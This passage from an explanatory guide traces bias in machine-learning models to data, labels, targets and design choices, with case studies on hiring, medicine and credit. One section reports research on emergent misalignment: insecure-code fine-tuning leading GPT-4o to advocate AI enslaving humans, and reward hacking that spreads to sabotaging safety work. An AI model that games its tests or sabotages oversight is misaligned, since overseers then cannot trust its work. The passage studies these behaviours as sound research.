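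The evidence for that is weak. Every frequency in the paper for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which implies that the count covered only about 2,100 words and that one extra "refused" would have changed the result. The comparison also leaves out the general text that developers trained the model on before it processed any hospital notes. A pattern missing from the notes could have come from that text.

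### Compression and other design choices

Developers often shrink a model so that it runs on a phone or costs less to use. One method, pruning, removes most of the weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities and pruned 95% of the weights from some of them. Average accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the rate at which the models wrongly labelled people as blond rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women.

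Those are relative increases in small rates. Men's rate went from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and women's from 4.12% to about 4.4%. Which group pruning hurt more also depends on the type of mistake, because the opposite mistake, failing to recognise blond hair, increased more for women (40.30%) than for men (8.41%).

The unpruned models already missed 62.65% of blond men but only 19.09% of blond women. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women 14%, so much of that gap is probably coverage error. Hooker and colleagues argue that pruning sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to preserve overall accuracy. Hooker's later paper makes a related point about training length and about differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much a model can learn from any one record. That limit can reduce accuracy most for groups with few records.

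The fault therefore comes from the engineers' choices and the thin data together, and fixing either one can help. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's reasons for not relying on the data alone. Overseers would need to know in advance which characteristics lead to harm, and they would need reliable labels for them throughout the dataset, which they rarely have. An investigator can find out how much a design choice contributes by undoing it. For example, if a gap in a compressed model disappears in the full-size one, compression caused it.

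### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order. Engineers control both with a number called a seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than ten times as much on pixelated ones. Models that detect eye disease showed similar variation on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

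The team calls this *underspecification*. Many rules can fit the same training data equally well, and which one a training run learns depends on chance. An ordinary test cannot distinguish them, because it contains the same kinds of cases as the training data.

The pruning experiment had a similar result. Models with half of their weights removed were about as accurate as the full-size ones, at 94.81% and 94.73%. But when Hooker and colleagues took a majority vote among 30 models of each kind, the votes differed on 638 photographs, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone.

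An investigator should retrain a model with several new random seeds before drawing conclusions about its overseers. If only some of the copies mark down women, the data did not determine that behaviour. This doesn't fully clear the overseers, who could have supplied cases that ruled the behaviour out, but it is very different from finding prejudice in their labels.

Comparing models from different companies is less informative. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a study by Rickman, who took 617 real records of people in long-term care, changed only the gendered words and asked language models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described the same problems in softer, more emotional terms when the patient appeared to be a woman, but Meta's Llama 3 did not. The article takes this as a sign that the bias came from one model's training choices, but the two companies also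 trained their models on different data. Separating the effects of design and data would require training both designs on the same dataset.

### Altered inputs and corrected labels

Rickman's method shows that a model responds to gender, but this does not prove that its labels were biased. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proves that a model can fail this kind of test even when its labels are perfectly fair. Suppose male applicants to a course more often have relevant work experience, and the application form does not record it. Masculine wording on the form will then help predict who does well, and a model trained on accurate results will give that wording some weight.

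The paper separates the two sources. In its setting, the change in score that a model shows when someone alters the apparent gender is:

change with biased labels = change with fair labels + (label bias) × (shift in apparent gender)

The label bias is the difference between how far the labels overrate men and how far they overrate women. The last factor measures how much more male the altered applications look. Suppose changing the name shifts a model's scores by 5 points when the model is trained on a panel's marks, but by only 2 when it is trained on corrected marks. The panel's marks then account for 3 of the 5 points. Without the second model, an investigator might blame the panel for all 5.

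### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment much like the earlier example of the maze with a green lamp. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

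Language models can fail in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten examples of a conversation in which a computer asks for missing numbers and then works out a sum. Each example had exactly two missing numbers. When the researchers gave Gopher a sum with nothing missing, it often asked a pointless question, such as what the number 6 was. The examples were all correct, but they fitted the rule "ask a question, then answer" as well as the rule "ask for whatever is missing".

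Coverage error is the likely cause in both experiments, as in the maze example, and for CoinRun the improvement after moving a few coins supports this. A tester can detect the problem only with a test in which the two possible goals lead to different behavior, and designing one requires having already thought of the second goal.

### When biased selection reverses the bias

Sometimes a model learns its target well but is biased in the opposite direction to its overseers. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows how this can happen when the outcome is known only for the people someone selected. For example, an employer learns how well applicants perform on the job only if it hires them.

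Suppose a manager assesses applicants from groups A and B whose CVs are identical. Based on the CVs alone, each applicant's expected performance is 50. Interviews revise that estimate to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70, each equally often in both groups. The manager hires anyone from group A who reaches 50 but requires 60 from group B, so the people hired average 60 in group A and 65 in group B. A model that has the CVs but not the interview notes will learn to prefer group B, because the manager held group B to a higher standard.

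In general, let μ be the average performance of all the applicants in a group with a given CV, *U* what the interview adds or subtracts, *c* the normal hiring threshold and τ the extra that the manager demands from the disfavoured group. The model's prediction for that group is:

μ + E[*U* | *U* ≥ *c* + τ − μ]

Raising τ removes people with lower *U*, so the average *U* of those who remain goes up. The model's prediction is right for the people hired but too high for applicants as a whole.

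The result depends on what the model predicts. The same manager's records can produce three different models:

| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, using only people hired | 60 | 65 | B |
| Whether the manager hired the applicant | 60% | 40% | A |
| Performance, counting everyone rejected as 0 | 36 | 26 | A |

The second row is the St George's program, which copied the decision itself. Rambachan and Roth call the result in the first row "bias reversal" and the results in the other two "bias inheritance". They tested all three targets on records from New York's stop-and-frisk program, in which police searched more than 350,000 pedestrians between 2008 and 2013. They simulated more biased police by deleting some of the less promising searches and setting a lower bar for searching Black pedestrians than white ones. As the simulated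 bias grew, a model that predicted contraband from the remaining searches placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models with the other two targets placed more there.

The result shows only that more bias in selection makes the model more favourable to the group than it would otherwise have been. The model may still treat the group unfairly overall. The proof also assumes that the outcome is recorded honestly, that the decision maker's extra information is useful, and that the model can identify the group, either directly or from other inputs. If it can't identify the group, the effect may go in either direction. An investigator who finds that a model favours women therefore can't infer that its overseers did too, and should first find out who is missing from the records.

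### A narrow fault that spreads

The hardest cases to interpret are those in which a real fault in the data leads to behaviour that the data never contained. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security hole and no warning. They asked the trained model open questions unrelated to programming. In about 20% of its answers to a selected set of these questions, it did things like recommend that AI enslave humanity or give dangerous advice, which the original GPT-4o did not do.

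In a second version of the training data, the user asked for the same kind of insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not enough to cause broad misalignment. One explanation is that the first set of examples fits a malicious assistant better than a helpful one, and that training moved the whole model towards that character. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found patterns of internal activity in language models that seem to control such personas.

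Kowal and colleagues also trained two smaller models on datasets in which half of the examples were sound and half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, mistaken mathematics or objectionable opinions. Another model rated the results for traits such as "evil". When the researchers removed the examples that their methods identified as most influential and trained again, the ratings fell substantially. This shows that the spread needed those examples, but the model may still have gone on to do things that the examples didn't contain, as it plainly did if the example was a wrong answer in arithmetic.

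Ordinary training can produce the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on tasks with cheatable tests, taken from Anthropic's own training program. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other settings. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

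Anthropic was responsible for the specification error, which was that the tests gave full marks to cheating, but nobody had rewarded sabotage. The model itself generalised from cheating to broader misbehaviour, and how far it did so depended on context. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. An investigator trying to explain the sabotage would therefore do better to look for any task in which the overseers had rewarded dishonest work, however minor, than to look for people who had approved of sabotage.

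### Reading the checks together

The table assumes that an investigator changes one thing at a time and measures the same behaviour before and after.

| Check | If the behaviour changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new seeds | The data did not settle the matter. Suspect coverage error or model error. | The cause is common to every run, whether it is the target, the data or the design. |
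| Train another architecture (a different kind of model) on the same data | At least one of the designs contributes model error. | Suspect the target or the data, unless both designs share a weakness. |
| Undo a design choice, such as pruning | That choice contributed model error. | Look for another cause. |
| Add more data, collected in the same way | If the problem shrinks, suspect coverage error. | Suspect specification error, model error or a flaw in how people collect the data. |
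| Retrain on corrected labels | The part that disappears was specification error. | Suspect coverage error, model error or a real link between the cue and the outcome. |
| Alter one input | The model relies on that cue, for reasons still unknown. | The model does not rely on that cue alone, but may use a stand-in for it. |

If a gap between groups persists across new seeds, other architectures and more data, but nobody can correct the labels, its cause remains unclear. It could be specification error, a real difference between the groups, or records that are just as selective in the new data as in the old. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a better measure of the goal.

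If a gap varies with the seed and shrinks with more data, its cause is ambiguous in another way. The data were too sparse for that model, but a simpler model might have done well with them. The same problem can then be described as coverage error or model error, and the overseers could fix it by collecting more data or by using a simpler model.

Corrected labels may also remove the gap in some runs and not in others. A single comparison then proves little, so the investigator has to average over many runs. Hall and colleagues used 20 for most of their tests. Doing so many runs is practical for a small classifier but rarely for a large language model, so even the company that trained a chatbot often cannot be sure what caused its behaviour.

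## Reading models trained on past hiring, admissions and medical decisions

A model whose target is a human decision, such as whether a panel accepted an applicant, can at best predict what those people would have decided. In the earlier notation, E[*Y* | *x*] is the share of applicants with inputs *x* whom the panel accepted. An applicant's merit affects that share only as far as the panel noticed and rewarded it. The effect of one assessor's bad mood mostly averages out over thousands of cases, but the effect of a habit that many assessors share, such as marking down foreign names at St George's, does not. We can therefore learn more from such a model about the people who made the decisions than about the people they judged. Psychologists have built models to study decision-makers in this way since at least the 1950s.

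### Policy capturing and the lens model

In *policy capturing*, a researcher collects a person's judgements on many cases and fits a regression, a formula that predicts each judgement as a weighted sum of the facts the person had. The weights describe the person's policy, even if the person could not have stated it. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who suggested using such formulas to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. The formula only has to give answers similar to the judge's, even if the judge does not calculate a weighted sum.

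The weights are hard to interpret when the facts, or *cues*, tend to occur together. If applicants with high test scores mostly come from selective colleges, a modest sample may not show which of the two impressed the panel. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that measures of a cue's importance often disagree then, and recommends the plain regression weight, which is the expected change in the rating when that cue changes by one unit.

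Weights show how a judge used the cues, but not whether the resulting judgments were accurate. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of Fritz Heider's, compares the judge's use of the cues with how they actually relate to the outcome. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship).

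The *lens-model equation* breaks that correlation into parts. It uses two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcome and one predicting the judgements. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out as follows:

*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r*ₐ, achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ, predictability, is the correlation between the outcomes and the first regression's predictions of them. It shows how much the cues can reveal.
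- *R*ₛ, consistency, is the correlation between the judgements and the second regression's predictions of them. It is high if the judge applies the same weights every time.
- *G*, matching, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high if the judge weighs the cues as the outcome does.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge makes good use of something missing from the cues, such as an applicant's answers in an interview, or combines the cues in a useful way that a weighted sum can't reproduce.

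The equation follows from writing each outcome and each judgement as a prediction plus a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with the predictions, so the only possible correlations are between the two predictions and between the two remainders. If the outcomes and judgements both have a variance of 1, the predictions have variances of *R*ₑ² and *R*ₛ², and the remainders have variances of 1 − *R*ₑ² and 1 − *R*ₛ². Multiplying each correlation by the two corresponding standard deviations gives the equation's two terms.

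Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and *C* only 0.05. Replacing a judge with a regression fitted to that judge's own decisions raises consistency to 1, which removes the second term and leaves *G* × *R*ₑ. This product averaged 0.64, so the copies were more accurate than the judges. Franglen's hope of removing inconsistencies at St George's was reasonable in that respect. But copying a judge leaves *G* unchanged, so if the judge puts weight on the wrong cue, the copy will do so in every case.

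### A graduate admissions committee

In 1971 Dawes published a study of admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where he worked. In spring 1969 the faculty rated 111 graduate students admitted between 1964 and 1967 on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes compared these ratings with the admissions committee's original assessments and with formulas that used three facts from each application: score on a standard entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the undergraduate college.

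| Predictor of the later ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The committee's own assessments | 0.19 |
| A model of the committee | 0.25 |
| A regression fitted to other students' later ratings | 0.38 |
| Random weights, on average | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 |

The random weights always had the sensible sign, so better grades never counted against anyone. The committee's weights were worse than these random ones. This counts against the explanation that the model beat the committee it copied because the committee had a good policy and applied it unevenly. As Dawes points out, that explanation requires the committee's weights to be better than weights chosen some other way. Two of the ordinary variables each predicted better alone than the committee did, according to the 1971 paper as quoted in Alpha Architect's *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013).

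The committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.24 and 0.56. The study also covers only students whom the committee admitted. Those with weak grades presumably got in because they were strong in some other way, which makes both grades and committee ratings look less useful than they would be among all applicants. The outcome measure was also professors' opinions of the students. Dawes defends it by arguing that professors' impressions largely determine a graduate's first job, but if the professors shared the committee's prejudices, their opinions would have made its choices look better than they were.

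Dawes also describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded specific features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. A model trained on the severity ratings would have learned to predict a label that contained almost no information about survival. Overseers with notes like these can instead train a model to predict the outcome from the experts' observations, rather than to predict the experts' verdict.

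A model of someone's decisions also depends on how the analyst prepares the inputs. When Robert Libby modelled 43 loan officers who were predicting bankruptcies, most officers were more accurate than their own models. Lewis Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models were then more accurate than the officers. An investigator should try such changes before concluding that a model shows how somebody decides.

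### Doctors who test for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), Mullainathan and Obermeyer applied the same comparison to emergency medicine with far more data, covering 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors there had to decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. A missed blockage can be fatal, but the definitive test is invasive and costs tens of thousands of dollars. The doctors tested patients on 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment.

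The researchers trained a model on 16,405 facts available when a patient arrived. They trained it to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, not whether a doctor would order one. The model therefore estimated the patient's risk, and the researchers could look for patterns in where doctors' decisions to test departed from that estimate.

The check was simple for patients the doctors did test, because their results were known. Tests led to treatment 1% of the time in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Tests on the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life they saved. The average across all tests was $89,714, which seems acceptable by the common threshold of $150,000, but by the same threshold doctors should not have ordered 62% of the tests.

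Under-testing was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they had information that was missing from the model's data, such as a patient's appearance or an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECG data for patients who had it, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. The original model's predictions implied that testing high-risk untested patients would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times as many as the doctors found in the same data. An investigator who counted each disagreement as a doctor's mistake would have greatly overestimated under-testing.

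The researchers instead looked at what happened to the untested patients. Within 30 days, 8.26% of those in the highest-risk group died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider testing at 2%. A doctor with even a slight suspicion of a heart problem will normally order an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. High-risk patients who got neither an ECG nor a test still had a rate of 4.3%, which suggests that doctors missed the danger in these patients rather than judging them too frail for treatment.

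A natural experiment gave more direct evidence. Testing was more common on some hospital shifts than on others, and a patient's arrival time largely determined which shift treated them. More testing had no detectable effect on patients overall. Among high-risk patients, however, mortality over the next year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least, a reduction of roughly a third. Attributing this difference to testing assumes that the shifts did not differ in other ways that affected high-risk patients. The researchers found few differences between the patients on different shifts, but they could not compare everything.

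To find out why doctors made these errors, the researchers built a series of risk models that used more and more variables and checked how well each one predicted the doctors' decisions. They did not train a separate model on those decisions, as Dawes did with the committee's. A model with 49 variables predicted the decisions best, whereas predicting the test results took 224. The extra variables helped to predict who had a blockage but not whom the doctors tested, which suggests that doctors ignored many small signs of risk.

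Doctors also gave some signs too much weight. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than other patients with the same predicted risk. Chest pain does indicate a blockage, but doctors reacted to it, and to other textbook symptoms, more strongly than the test results justified. They gave too little weight to past laboratory results and vital signs. In the lens model, these are all cues whose weight in the judge's decision differs from their weight in predicting the outcome.

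If the hospital had trained a model to predict whether a doctor would order a test, the model would probably have learned to overrate chest pain and miss the same high-risk patients as the doctors did. Its errors would have been evidence about the doctors' judgement rather than about greed or excessive caution, because those motives can explain too many tests but not why doctors also missed patients who needed one. Shifts that tested less did so for patients at every level of risk. They tested 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the shifts that tested most. Paying doctors to order fewer tests could therefore lead to more deaths unless they also became better at choosing whom to test.

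### Amazon's résumé tool

Unlike the heart-attack study, the best-known case in hiring doesn't include the decisions, the outcomes or a way to test rival explanations. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The report relied on five unnamed people familiar with the work. By 2015 the company had realised that the programs did not treat men and women equally for software and other technical jobs. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in a club's name, and graduates of two women's colleges.

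Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral. It abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out that the programs would find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though that headline implies regular use. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations.

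Amazon never published the training data, the code, the size of the penalty or the number of women it affected. It also never said what the programs were trained to predict, and without that nobody can tell what the penalty shows about the company. A shortage of women in the training data does not by itself make a model reject them, although the usual explanation, given in Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), is that the programs learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men. Suppose that 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each. Given enough data, a model trained to predict who gets hired will learn that women are as likely to be hired as men.

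Several explanations would fit what Reuters reported:

- **Past recruiters preferred men.** If the company had hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women with similar résumés, a model of its decisions would learn the difference.
- **The programs looked for résumés like those of existing staff.** Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, takes this view. In the example, 90 of the 100 people hired are men, so the word "women's" would look unusual even though recruiters had treated everyone equally. The fault would lie in the choice of target.
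- **The data were too thin.** Reuters reported that the team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms. Few résumés for any one technical job would have contained "women's", and a handful of weak applications could have given the word a bad score.
- **The programs did not work.** They often recommended unqualified people, and the results came out "almost at random", in the words of the version that Arab News (2018) printed under the same headline. A model that has not learned its target is poor evidence about the people who set it.

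Commentators usually assume the first explanation, and it may be right. Amazon could have checked it without using the programs, by comparing the past hiring rates of men and women with similar qualifications. Retraining the models with new random seeds would have helped to test the third explanation. The report is good evidence that Amazon's engineers noticed a problem and could not fix it to their satisfaction, but it does not show that Amazon's recruiters discriminated against women.

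### Changing one attribute and removing it

An investigator with access to such a tool could test it the way Rickman tested models on care records, for example by changing "women's chess club" to "chess club" in several hundred real résumés. The investigator should then change other details, such as the first name or college, one at a time. Finally, the investigator should change several details together, because a model might treat Black men and white women quite differently from what the separate effects of race and gender would suggest.

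This test is least useful when engineers have deleted the attribute. Suppose that a past panel took *b* points off every woman's score, and engineers remove gender from the records before training a model on the panel's scores. For an application with remaining inputs *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the share of women among past applicants with those inputs. The model's best prediction is the score a man with the same inputs would have received, minus *b* × *p*(*x*). The part of the gap between men and women that comes from the penalty is then:

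*b* × (average *p*(*x*) among women − average *p*(*x*) among men)

In an invented example, 450 of 1,000 applicants are women, and the panel took three points off each woman's score because of her sex. A hundred applicants, 90 of them women, attended a college that used to admit only women. The average deductions depend on how much the other inputs reveal about an applicant's sex.

| What the remaining inputs reveal | Women lose | Men lose | Gap |
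|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about gender | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Whether the applicant attended the college | 1.50 | 1.23 | 0.27 |
| Everyone's gender | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

When the data contain only one modest clue to gender, deleting gender removes most of the gap, though anyone from the college, including its ten men, now loses 2.7 points while everyone else loses 1.2. A résumé contains many more clues. Reuters reported that Amazon's programs favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Each word is only weak evidence of gender, but a model that uses thousands of them can get close to the bottom row, and neutralising the word "women's" would then achieve very little.

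A tester who changes only the recorded gender would find no effect in any of the three rows, because the model no longer receives that input. Changing the college would reveal a drop of 1.5 points. A tester should therefore also change likely stand-ins for gender, and compare the average scores of men and women with the same relevant qualifications. This comparison can detect the effects of stand-ins that nobody thought to test, but it requires a fair measure of qualifications.

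Deleting every stand-in is rarely sensible either, since a college or job title may also reflect an applicant's skills. A second model that predicts job performance can help separate the two roles, as in the lens model. If attending a college lowers the predicted chance of being hired but not predicted job performance, recruiters probably gave it too much weight. But the performance model can learn only from people the employer hired, so an investigator has to allow for the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described.

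### Language models that screen résumés

An employer that screens résumés with a general-purpose language model has usually not trained the model on its own hiring decisions. The developer trained it on a vast amount of text and then tuned it on human ratings and other examples. A test can show that an applicant's name affects the model's output, but this effect may have nothing to do with whom the employer hired in the past.

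Recent experiments also found biases that differ from the familiar pattern of employers preferring men. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with applicants' race and gender assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, but gave Black men lower ones. At a typical cutoff, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. Varying only race or only gender would have missed part of this pattern.

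In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that the measured bias depends on how the tester describes the job. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men in every model tested. The models also reacted to less direct clues, such as an applicant's college, and this did not show in their written reasoning.

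Both experiments used models that newer ones have replaced, so the size and even the direction of the effects may have changed. But the experiments show why a model's bias is weak evidence about the employer using it. If a model is biased, companies with very different hiring records would get much the same result from it. A preference for women might come from the model's initial training text, from raters who rewarded answers that seemed fair, or from a developer's attempt to counteract a bias toward men. Comparing a model before and after tuning could distinguish some of these causes, but developers of commercial models rarely release the earlier version.

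The employer is still responsible for choosing the tool, writing its instructions, setting the cutoff and deciding whether to test it. An investigator can examine those choices directly. For instance, if the bias appears only with the employer's job description, its wording contributed to the bias.

When an employer trains the general model further on its own past decisions, the investigator should test the model before and after that training. Suppose the general model scores women two points higher than men with the same résumés, and the employer's version scores them one point lower. The employer's training moved the gap by three points, although the final tool shows a gap of only one. To check whether the decisions caused this shift, rather than some side effect of further training, the investigator can train another copy of the general model on the same résumés with the decisions randomly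 shuffled among them. If that copy still scores women two points higher, the employer's real decisions caused the change. Those decisions could still reflect a real difference between past applicants, so the next step is to examine the decisions themselves.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing who is legally responsible for hiring software. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports Mobley's claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

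As of early December 2026, the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Its rulings so far concern which claims may proceed and who may bring them. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which let other applicants join, and more than 15,000 have. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the court let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

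On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective, and that employers, not Workday, decided whom to reject. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. These are one side's arguments. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

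In one of its arguments, Workday compares the employers to which the plaintiffs applied. Of these, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This is weak evidence because most applications to any employer end that way, so the outcomes would sound alike even if the software had substantially lowered older applicants' chances. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications at the same employers, before and after those employers switched the feature on. This test would need applicants' ages, or estimates of them from something like graduation dates.

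Even clear proof of a disparity would not show what caused it. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. One feature compares a résumé with a job posting, which need not involve any employer's past decisions. To connect a disparity to biased recruiters, the plaintiffs would have to show what data each feature was trained on and whose decisions, if any, that data included.

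The law can assign responsibility without settling that question. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An employer there can be held liable even if the bias came entirely from the company that built the software.

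## Reading credit models trained on stand-ins and incomplete records

Hiring models often copy past decisions because nobody recorded a better outcome to train on. Lenders can see whether borrowers repay or default, and most credit models try to predict this. In principle, a lender can use such a model to correct its old prejudices. But some lenders train on data that is easier to obtain than repayment records, and the rest have repayment records only for the people they lent to.

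Every credit model rejects some applicants who would have repaid, but four faults can make this mistake common within a group of similar applicants.

| Fault | What it shows about the lender | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a proxy for repayment | It chose to predict the wrong thing | Compare repayment among borrowers with equal scores |
| An input is a proxy, such as her college's record in place of her own | It judged her partly by other people | Check whether the input improves predictions of repayment, with and without race or sex in the model |
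| Her credit file is too thin | It has little information about her, perhaps through no fault of its own | Train a separate model for each group, then compare people with similar files |
| The lender rejected most people like her in the past | Its earlier decisions limited what it could learn | Approve a few such applicants at random, or find out how they repaid other loans |

### Proxies as targets and as inputs

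Lending models can also be trained on a proxy, as the health algorithm was trained on medical cost. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses African data in which the label is whether someone has a bank account. The paper treats account ownership as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all, and warns that it does not measure default. Whether people have accounts depends partly on whether there is a branch or agent nearby. A lender that mistook the scores for measures of creditworthiness would turn away reliable people who live far from a bank, even if the model predicted account ownership perfectly.

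A proxy input can improve predictions of repayment, so finding one in a model does not prove anything is wrong. An investigator with repayment records can first check whether the input makes predictions for new borrowers more accurate, then add race to the model purely as a diagnosis. Suppose each extra point in a college's default rate raises an applicant's predicted risk by 2 points before race is added, but by only 0.5 points afterward. Most of the input's weight then came from its correlation with race. The remaining 0.5 points reflect a difference between colleges among applicants of the same race.

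### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, an American company that makes and refinances student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle a case that involved both kinds of proxy. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced the settlement in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out allegations that Earnest denied and no court ruled on.

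One allegation concerns the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college to show how often its former students default on their loans. Earnest's refinancing model gave applicants points based on their college's rate until September 2017. The office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be denied loans or offered worse terms. Two applicants with the same income and credit history could get different scores because former students of their colleges had defaulted at different rates.

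The document does not report the size of this disparity or whether the rate helped predict default among Earnest's own applicants. According to the document, people chose the scorecard's variables and weights because they expected them to predict default, so the model did not learn to use the rate from data. As with Franglen's program at St George's, the weight on the college's rate is evidence of what the designers believed.

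The press release says that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. The settlement document separately alleges that staff picked the refinancing model's variables without a firm procedure for checking that they would predict default, and that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, wholly or partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Only the later model had a proxy target, because its designers used past decisions in place of repayment.

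Those decisions had come from the scorecard and from staff who could override it until 2018. The office alleged that Earnest had no written policy on when to make exceptions, and that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different outcomes. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. A model that copied these decisions might have reproduced some of the effect of the college default rate through stand-ins, even without the rate as an input, as a hiring model can with gender.

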